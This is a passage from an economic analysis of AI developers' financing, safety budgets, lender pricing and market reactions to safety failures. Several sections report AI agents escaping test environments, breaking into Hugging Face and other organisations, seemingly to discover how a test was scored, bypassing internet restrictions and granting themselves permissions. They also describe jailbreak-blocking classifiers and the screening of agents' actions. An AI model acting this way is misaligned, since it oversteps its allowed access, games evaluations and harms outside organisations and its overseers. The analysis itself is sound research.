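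Analysts call this circular financing because some of the money a supplier invests comes back to it as sales. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026). These are different kinds of exposure, so their sum would be misleading. About $320 billion of the debt was connected with the companies receiving the investments, including debt that the investors had guaranteed.

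The IMF's main concern was that a developer's failure could cause an investor several losses. The investor's shares in the developer would fall in value, the developer's debts might go unpaid, and the sales the investor expected would disappear. The IMF had been less worried in April, when it described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as "modest currently" in its summary.

A supplier that owns a stake in a customer has good reason to rescue it from failure. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the price set in Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Suppose Anthropic ran $20 billion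 short and its failure would cut the value of Amazon's stake by a quarter. Amazon would lose about $40 billion by refusing to help, so it would be better off giving Anthropic the $20 billion even if it never got the money back. Amazon would then be in the position of the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, which pays a second instalment because it has already spent the first.

But Google's parent company, Alphabet, also held a stake in Anthropic, worth about $149 billion, and would benefit from a rescue too, so Amazon and Alphabet might each wait for the other to pay. Both also compete with Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out, and might prefer to hire its staff and take over its customers. A rescuer would probably also demand new shares at a low price, which would leave the existing owners with less. Private support therefore makes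 a developer less likely to close, but doesn't necessarily protect its owners from loss.

Chip makers also support companies by promising to pay if others don't. Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, cannot sell before April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion to help OpenAI lease computing capacity, according to Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies*. The guarantee would give the companies leasing to OpenAI less reason to examine its finances. Nvidia would have more reason to examine them, but it also profits when OpenAI needs more chips.

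Many of these obligations are hard to see from outside. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), describes a common arrangement in which investors set up a separate company that borrows money and builds a data centre. A large cloud company takes a minority stake and promises to rent the building for many years, and it may guarantee some of the debt. The loan doesn't appear among the cloud company's debts, although the cloud company may have to pay if the project fails.

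The European Central Bank (ECB) counted $4.5 trillion of such commitments at eight US technology companies, including Anthropic, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. The BIS also found that companies often disclose little about the terms of circular deals and might pledge the same asset more than once, as Quartz (2026) reports. Lenders can't easily discipline a company when they don't know how much it owes.

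These connections weaken Sacks's argument against a bailout. Competitors can replace a developer that fails because of its own mistakes, but if customers everywhere spent less on AI than investors expected, several developers and their suppliers could be in trouble at the same time. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world output by as much as 0.4 percent by 2028. That would be a much smaller shock than the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks, so even a general slump in AI might not lead to a rescue.

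### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, gives an unusually detailed view of one developer's budget. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this used no cash. That part arose because Anthropic became more valuable, which raised the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares.

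thezvi reads the filing as showing about $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Operating losses at the third-quarter rate would take more than 50 years to use up $131 billion.

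Anthropic's future bills are a much greater threat than its current losses. The public filing blacks out the total of its computing commitments, so press estimates differ:

- Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gave $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft.
- MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, a figure that mixes firm commitments with possible spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).
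- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the contracts and reached about $800 billion.
- The Business Times put the total at nearly $900 billion in November.

The filing does give amounts for some individual contracts. The largest one that Hindustan Times lists is with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

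IBTimes UK reports that about 80 percent of the $518 billion in the draft was for contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel or would have to pay for whether or not it used the computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. According to The Business Times, Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. It also has staff and other costs to pay, so its sales need to keep growing.

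The contracts give suppliers a reason to help Anthropic if it gets into difficulty, since the suppliers have built data centres for it. But until a supplier agrees to lower a bill, the contracts make Anthropic's budget harder and add to the pressure to release quickly. The suppliers may also be unable to help. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that some of them rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that the computing it had ordered might arrive late or not at all if this financing became unavailable.

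Anthropic priced the shares in its planned sale at $83 on 18 November, above its intended range of $70 to $78, and became a public company the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares, so it received about $79 billion before fees.

At that valuation, Anthropic is far from judgment-proof for most accidents and could easily pay for the $10 billion failure in the earlier example. An expected rescue would matter mainly for harms of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, or after a collapse in the company's value.

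### What lenders charge

The price of insurance against default gives some idea of how likely lenders think default is. The buyer of this insurance, called a credit default swap, pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. In late November 2025, insuring the debt of Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, cost 1.25 percent of the insured amount per year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). A year later it cost almost three times as much.

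The premiums below for July 2026 come from Protos, those for October from Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, and those for November from the German article *KI-Schulden* (2026). SoftBank is a Japanese company that invests heavily in AI.

| Borrower | July 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | Late November 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years (November) |
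|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8.55% | Over 10% | 13.14% | 67% |
| SoftBank | – | 4.24% | 5.01% | 34% |
| Oracle | 2.15% | 2.88% | 3.56% | 26% |
| Alphabet | 0.67% | – | 0.94% | 8% |

The last column is a rough calculation. If lenders would lose a fraction L of their money in a default, a yearly premium s implies that the probability of default within five years is

1 − exp(−5s/L)

The table uses an L of 60 percent, a common assumption. For CoreWeave, the result is close to the 68 percent reported in *KI-Schulden*. These probabilities are likely too high as forecasts, because insurance sellers also charge for bearing the risk. The market is also small enough that a few trades can move the price.

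Even so, the premiums show that lenders think these companies could fail. CoreWeave is especially informative because Nvidia has promised in writing to buy its spare capacity, yet some CoreWeave bonds still yielded 15 percent, according to The Daily Upside. Nvidia did not promise to repay CoreWeave's debts, and lenders seem to have taken that into account.

The premium on Nvidia's own debt doubled in July 2026, to about 0.82 percent. Protos links the latest jump to a report that Nvidia was preparing AI commitments of more than $750 billion, including the possible guarantee for OpenAI. This suggests that lenders thought Nvidia might have to pay out on these commitments.

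All of this evidence concerns suppliers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic could be financially safer or riskier than the companies that build their data centres, and a government might rescue a developer but let its data-centre landlord go bankrupt.

### Plentiful capital or an expected rescue

A developer may be able to spend heavily because investors expect large profits or because it has a soft budget. The two cases are hard to tell apart while funding continues, but only a soft budget weakens the penalty for failure.

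The clearest sign that lenders expect a rescue would be an interest rate lower than the company's risk warrants. Suppose a company has a 6 percent chance of running out of money each year, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent of what it owes them. They should charge about 3.6 percentage points of extra interest. If they expect a rescue in half of these cases, they will charge only 1.8 points extra. A premium of 1.8 points could also mean that the company is half as likely to run out of money, so an observer needs a separate estimate of that risk. Rating agencies already publish such estimates for banks, with one rating that includes expected government support and one that excludes it.

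Share prices can also help show whether investors expect a rescue. A rescue that protected lenders but wiped out shareholders would make debt look safe without making shares more valuable. However, *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), a BIS bulletin, found that share prices had "run far ahead of debt market pricing". One would expect this gap if shareholders were hoping for enormous profits while lenders, who don't share in them, worried about being repaid.

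The same contrast between lenders and share investors appeared in the autumn. AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and JPMorgan was among the banks limiting their exposure, according to IBTimes UK's *The Global Economy Is Betting Heavily on AI* (2026). Yet investors wanted several times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer. Plentiful capital explains this contrast better than an expected rescue of lenders. Lenders could still be counting on a small chance of rescue, since premiums might otherwise have been even higher.

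Researchers could also look at how the price of insuring debt moved when officials spoke. If lenders had been relying on the government, Sacks's statement should have raised that price for companies that depend on OpenAI. Oracle's premium reached a three-year high that month. But banks were also arranging about $56 billion of loans for data centres that Oracle would rent, and the investment bank Morgan Stanley attributed much of the demand for insurance to lenders protecting themselves against losses on such loans. Daily prices from 4 to 7 November 2025 would give a better test.

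### Financing and safety spending

None of this evidence shows that any developer spent less on safety because it expected a rescue, or more because it had plenty of money. The premiums measure only the risk of default. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, but acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

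Researchers could test whether developers neglect safety because they expect a rescue or because money is short by looking at what happens when a backer withdraws its support. The share of resources that developers put into safety should rise if the expected rescue was making them careless, and fall if the cause was a shortage of money. The test would require several years of comparable safety figures from each developer, along with the dates on which its backers made or withdrew their promises.

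## What AI developers report spending on safety

No frontier developer appears to publish an annual safety budget. The available substitutes are one company's estimate for one week, a promise that OpenAI reportedly broke, and the pauses that companies accepted in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements that developers could publish regularly, including how they divide their compute. It also reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment,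 evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of safety work.

These percentages exclude the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to S-1 figures in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If 70 percent of that went to research, and 6 percent of the research portion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $230 million on safety compute in the quarter, or 4 percent of the total, excluding safety staff salaries. Anthropic's compute spending had quadrupled in a year, so its spending on safety compute could also have quadrupled without any increase in safety's share.

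The true share could be higher than 6 percent, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The share could also be lower in an ordinary week, because Anthropic's researchers may have run extra tests in response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and it turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Gan notes that the estimate relies on "best-effort labels" for the one week.

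Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give a figure for safety spending. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Indian Express. It described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use, and said it plans this pool as a whole rather than assessing each workload separately. Anthropic may therefore not keep accounts from which anyone could calculate a safety budget.

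Outsiders may eventually be able to check the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measurements like these. It also expects that the numbers would change if developers coordinated on how fast to advance.

OpenAI has published the growth in its safety work but not safety's share of its total research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers spent 77 percent more documented workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and it came from new hires and from researchers who moved over from other work. But OpenAI's total research staff may also have grown. If total workweeks rose by 50 percent, safety's share would have risen by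 only 18 percent, for example from 10 to 11.8 percent.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it had been promised. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. These accounts come from unnamed sources and a departing manager and may be incomplete, but OpenAI does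 not appear to have published figures that contradict them.

OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's compute doubled every year, it could have kept the promise while safety's share fell to 1.25 percent of the total after four years. The promise named no auditor and no penalty, so nobody outside the company could verify that OpenAI was keeping it or penalize it for breaking it.

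### Guesses, paper counts and grades

One online estimate, EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, puts safety at 5 to 8 percent of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, and at 1 to 3 percent of its competitors' costs. These figures are guesses, since the companies publish no accounts that would support them. The categories also overlap, because a safety researcher's salary and experiments could be counted under safety or in the table's separate rows for staff and computing.

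Published research is a rough check on how companies divide their effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles and dates of research from the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to classify each piece as safety research or not, based on its title. Finke estimated that the proportion of safety research had fallen over time at Anthropic.

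The method counts a short blog post and a year-long project as one item each. It also compares Google DeepMind's index of papers with the other two companies' blogs, which are partly promotional. Finke suggests counting authors as a better measure of effort.

Finke recommends the AI Safety Index as a better guide. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has independent experts grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

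The grades reflect what companies do and disclose, so they can't be converted into spending figures. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan may get a better grade than one that spends the same amount but discloses less. The grades suggest that the leading developers were ahead of their rivals but that none of them did well.

### How much would be enough

The best-known benchmark comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent would have to rise more than fivefold to meet it. The benchmark is a judgment about priorities, and Bengio and colleagues did not calculate how much risk that spending would remove. Their category is also broader than Anthropic's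 because it includes ethical use.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

His second comparison uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, or about 5 percent of output a year if spread over 20 years.

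Paying this much is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. Jones therefore also models spending with varying effectiveness. He finds that the best amount is at least 1 percent of output a year in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, 1 percent is about $300 billion a year. The rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute is less than $1 billion a year.

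Jones's benchmark shows that current spending would be too low even if the risk were much smaller than Jones assumes, provided that additional spending worked reasonably well. The benchmark is for society as a whole, including governments, so no single developer is responsible for the entire difference between it and current spending. It also doesn't imply that safety researchers could make good use of $300 billion next year.

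### What more safety would cost customers

Compute used for safety could instead serve customers or train a better model. Gan compares taking safety compute from each of these uses. The scenario comes from the paper on racing companies, where full-speed development lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but here a regulator directs a single developer. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 45 percent in serving customers and 5 percent in safety. Gan assumes this split, but the safety share is close to the rough 4 percent calculated for Anthropic.

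In the model, the value of services to customers rises with the square root of the compute they receive. Reducing their share from 45 percent to i therefore costs them the following fraction of their services:

1 − √(i / 45%)

If customers accept a loss of 11.5 percent, about the same as going without the service for two of the 18 months, their share of compute falls to 35.2 percent and safety's rises to 14.8 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Tripling safety compute speeds up safety learning by only 36 percent, because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

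Doing more safety work early improves the result considerably. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less from early cuts because compute is scarcer and models are weaker then. The best plan for an 11.5 percent loss starts by devoting more than a third of compute to safety and returns to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent without delaying any new capability.

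| Services customers lose | Constant safety share | Catastrophe, constant share | Catastrophe, best timing | Catastrophe, best timing with research cuts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

In the first four columns, all the extra safety compute is taken from customers. In the last column, the regulator can also reduce capability research, which becomes more useful as customers have less compute left to give up. If customers lose 69.1 percent of their services, they are left with 4.3 percent of compute.

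Gan's formulas also allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to reach the one-third benchmark, if research compute is treated as the research budget. If all the extra compute came from serving customers, safety would need 25 percent of total compute. Customers would lose about a quarter of their services, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 46 percent. If the compute came from capability research instead, the research budget would not grow, so safety would need only 18 percent of the total. Development would take 1.8 months longer, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 47 percent.

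These percentages again depend on the assumed risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, an 11.5 percent loss, timed as well as possible, lowers it to 14 percent. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond, and racing companies may speed up when everyone has to do more safety work.

### Customers or capability research

A unit of compute supports the same amount of safety research whether it comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. In Gan's baseline, taking it from capability research reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more, because it also slows capability progress.

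The slowdown also affects customers, because better models reach them later. They may also have to wait longer for more compute, since the chips used for capability research could serve them once that research stops at the end of the scenario. If all of those chips can serve customers, each unit of lost service reduces hazard by 0.084 when the compute is taken from customers and by 0.062 when it is taken from research, so taking it from customers loses less service for the same reduction in hazard. If none of the chips can, perhaps because they were designed for training, the figure for research is 0.111, and taking compute from research loses less service. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after development ends.

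The best place to take compute from also depends on how much capability research already has. A developer that puts 65 percent of its compute into capability research gains little speed from the last few percentage points, so it can give them up with little delay. Above a research share of about 64 percent, the developer loses less by taking compute from capability research, even if customers could use every chip this freed.

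Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to check which side of that line a real company is on. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take any extra compute for safety from capability research, particularly since its customers already want more than it can supply.

That conclusion is plausible, but the accounts don't establish it. The 73 percent includes free users, Anthropic's own use of its models and some safety work, so capability research could still be below 64 percent. The comparable figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just under that threshold. Gan cites estimates for OpenAI that fell from about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A rule based on this threshold could result in opposite instructions for two companies, or for the same company a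 year apart.

An auditor would also have to decide what counts as safety research. When safety work also makes models more capable, a company can meet its safety quota while slowing down less than the regulator intended. Gan compares 13 possible safety technologies and finds that knowing whether safety work also improves capability is worth more to a regulator than knowing whether safety research is unproductive. Anthropic counts work evenly balanced between the two as capability research, which would guard against exaggerating safety work, but a company facing a legal minimum would have a reason to count it as safety research.

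### The running cost of safeguards

Developers have measured the cost of some safeguards much more precisely than their total safety spending. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's restrictions from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and wrongly blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic.

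A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) described a version that uses less compute. A small program checks every conversation by reading signals from inside the model. It passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer. Anthropic put the extra compute at about 1 percent, and the system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

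For a developer that uses 27 percent of its compute to serve customers, the 2025 classifiers would take up about 5 percent of all compute if they screened everything. That is more than the rough estimate for all of Anthropic's safety research. The 2026 version would take about 0.3 percent. Lower safety spending can therefore mean that researchers have found a way to provide the same protection with less compute. Companies would get no credit for this under a rule that only required them to spend a certain percentage on safety.

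Safeguards against misuse, such as a classifier that recognises questions about chemical weapons, won't stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. To prevent that, Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they carry them out. Soni reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Anthropic did not say what this screening cost.

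### What the pauses cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, according to an August report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations since April during tests it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported.

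Both companies then stopped some of their work. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused part of its training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

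OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. This time it paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

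A pause, like any delay for safety, is a form of safety spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which thezvi says was 45 percent higher than in the previous quarter. If a pause delayed all growth by two weeks at a company with these figures, its quarterly revenue would be about 5.6 percent lower, a loss of roughly $930 million. That is four times the rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on safety compute in a quarter.

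The real cost was probably smaller. A company that pauses one kind of training can continue others, move its researchers to other work, and use the idle chips to serve more customers. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so a pause in training could raise its revenue for a few weeks. The main loss would come later, if a rival released a better model first.

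### Restraint without fines

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these costs before any regulator had fined them over the incidents, although official inquiries were under way by the autumn. This is evidence against the theory's simplest prediction, that a company facing no penalty will do nothing. But both companies could still lose customers or face new laws, and their staff may have been alarmed.

The developers also had a commercial reason to act. A company that wants businesses to give AI agents access to their computers has to show that the agents will stay within the limits set for them. An agent that can escape from a test might also damage the developer's own systems. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would spend to prevent a harm that customers would never notice.

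OpenAI says that growth in its safety and alignment work "picked up significantly" after its response to the Hugging Face incident. The timing suggests that visible failures had a strong effect on this work. OpenAI's agents had broken into a well-known company that could tell the public. A company that discovered a similar problem privately would face much less pressure to stop. OpenAI has since said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, which would make such problems harder to keep quiet if the reports are complete.

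Advance commitments to stop have become weaker. In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It removed this unconditional promise in February 2026, when Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Race theory predicts this change. Anthropic's pauses that summer were therefore decisions it made at the time, and it could have decided otherwise.

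METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to its researchers but redacted much of the published report, which makes the finding harder to check.

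Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in November that the company would soon publish its own assessment against the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

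## How customers, investors and insurers have reacted to safety failures

OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused some of their work in 2026 because they feared losing customers, but there is little sign that many customers left. There is also little evidence that investors or insurers charge developers more for weak safety. In the clearest reaction from a large buyer, the Pentagon penalized a developer for its restrictions rather than for weak safety, excluding Anthropic's products from its contracts after the company refused to lift limits on how the military could use them.

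### Revenue after the break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at just over $40 billion. By 29 September it was nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. If both figures are right, the run rate rose by up to three-quarters in under seven weeks.

That makes a mass departure very unlikely, but the incident may still have cost OpenAI some revenue. OpenAI began rolling out a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and the company might have grown even faster without the break-in. The August figure appeared four weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it is a poor measure of revenue beforehand. Axios reported "annual recurring revenue", which companies often calculate from subscriptions and long-term contracts alone, so the two figures may not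 measure the same thing.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Revenue rose 47 percent, according to updated figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50* (2026), after more than doubling in the second quarter. But thezvi attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, problems with data retention, competition from Astra and perhaps the time of year. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had also suspended access to two of its most advanced models for several weeks in June and reworked their safeguards before restoring access.

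If customers were punishing break-ins, OpenAI should have suffered at least as much as Anthropic, but thezvi thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI that quarter. A better test would compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before an incident with those whose came up just after. Contract prices could also show whether buyers pay more for a model with stronger safeguards. A survey would be weaker evidence, because buyers can say safety matters without giving anything up for it.

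Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, according to Boston 25 News, so it evidently thinks some buyers care about it. In Tsoy's model, such customers pay for safety that saves them money. But the agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, not while working for a customer, so customers had a selfish reason to react only if they thought an agent might do something similar on their own computers.

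Anthropic's contracts cap what it owes customers, but the company warns in its prospectus that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for harm done by autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent could, for instance, delete a customer's data or make a payment that is hard to reverse. If a cap holds, the customer bears any loss above it and can penalize Anthropic only by leaving.

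A few customers and sales channels bring in much of Anthropic's revenue, so losing one could hurt the company a great deal. Boston 25 News names Microsoft and SpaceX among these customers. Both would find it awkward to punish Anthropic, since they also sell it computing power and Microsoft has agreed to invest in it.

### What investors learn about safety failures

Investors can penalize a developer only for risks they know about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in securities filings. The filings covered half of the incidents that the researchers could match to a company, nearly always because the company had already disclosed that type of risk. They covered system failures much more often than harms to society. The results suggest that companies disclose the missing risks only when someone can hold them accountable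 for the harm.

When a company doesn't disclose a harm, investors may be missing a real financial risk, or the harm may have cost the company nothing, so it had nothing to report. *Whose Risks Count?* leaves this question to future research, which could link the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that harmful uses of its models could lead to lost customers, lower revenue and legal liability, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The company also says that models have got around network restrictions and granted themselves permissions they did not have, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These warnings explain how a failure could cost shareholders money, but not how likely or how large the losses are.

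An industry-wide backlash, which the prospectus also warns of, would do little to deter a developer in a race if what matters most is its position relative to rivals. Suppose there are four developers, and an incident at one costs it $6 billion in lost business. If its customers move to the other three, it falls behind and its rivals profit from having been careful. If customers instead lose trust in AI generally, each developer might lose $6 billion, which would leave the one responsible no further behind than before.

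### Share prices after AI incidents

Economists measure how investors react to news with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and subtract this from its actual movement:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent. If the market falls 2 percent on the day of an incident, the share's expected return is −3 percent. If the share falls 7 percent, its abnormal return is −4 percent. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over several days, because news takes time to spread.

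*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applies this method to five US financial companies. Their average abnormal return shortly after an AI incident was −21.04 percent, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days. Five companies are too few to support a general conclusion, because one very large loss could account for most of the average. These companies use AI in their business rather than develop it, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would treat a developer.

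Research on cyberattacks is another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering incidents from 2012 to 2022, finds no statistically significant effect across the market, unlike earlier research. It corrects for the wider swings in share prices around an incident, when a fall that would be unusual on a quiet day may be due to chance. It also corrects for the tendency of companies' shares to move together, which means that several falls in the same week are not independent evidence.

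Investors react to news that AI has become more capable. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines releases of new models from five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. From the day of a release until five days later, the shares most sensitive to AI news outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7 percent. After adjusting for other known influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant. The study covers model releases, not safety failures, and measures the effect on companies exposed to AI in general.

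Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when their agents broke into other organisations, so nobody could do an ordinary event study of those incidents. Anthropic has had a share price since 19 November 2026, but the company's size will make most penalties hard to detect. If its abnormal return typically varies by 4 percent a day, the typical variation over three days is 4 × √3, or about 7 percent. A single incident would have to move the price by nearly 14 percent to stand out from chance at the usual 95 percent level. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $200 billion. A $10 billion bill for damages would lower its value by only 0.7 percent. Averaging 25 similar incidents would reduce the detectable effect to about $40 billion each, which is still four times the size of that bill.

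Comparing a developer's share price with its rivals' can also mismeasure the market's penalty for a safety failure, because the failure may move the rivals' prices too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chip maker Intel that raises the share price of its competitor AMD. That raises an index that includes AMD and makes Intel's loss look larger by comparison. With AI, the error could go either way. If a developer's shares fall 6 percent after an incident and its rivals' fall 4 percent because investors fear regulation, the measured penalty is only 2 percent. If the rivals' shares instead gain 2 percent, the measured penalty is 8 percent.

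### Investors in Anthropic's share sale

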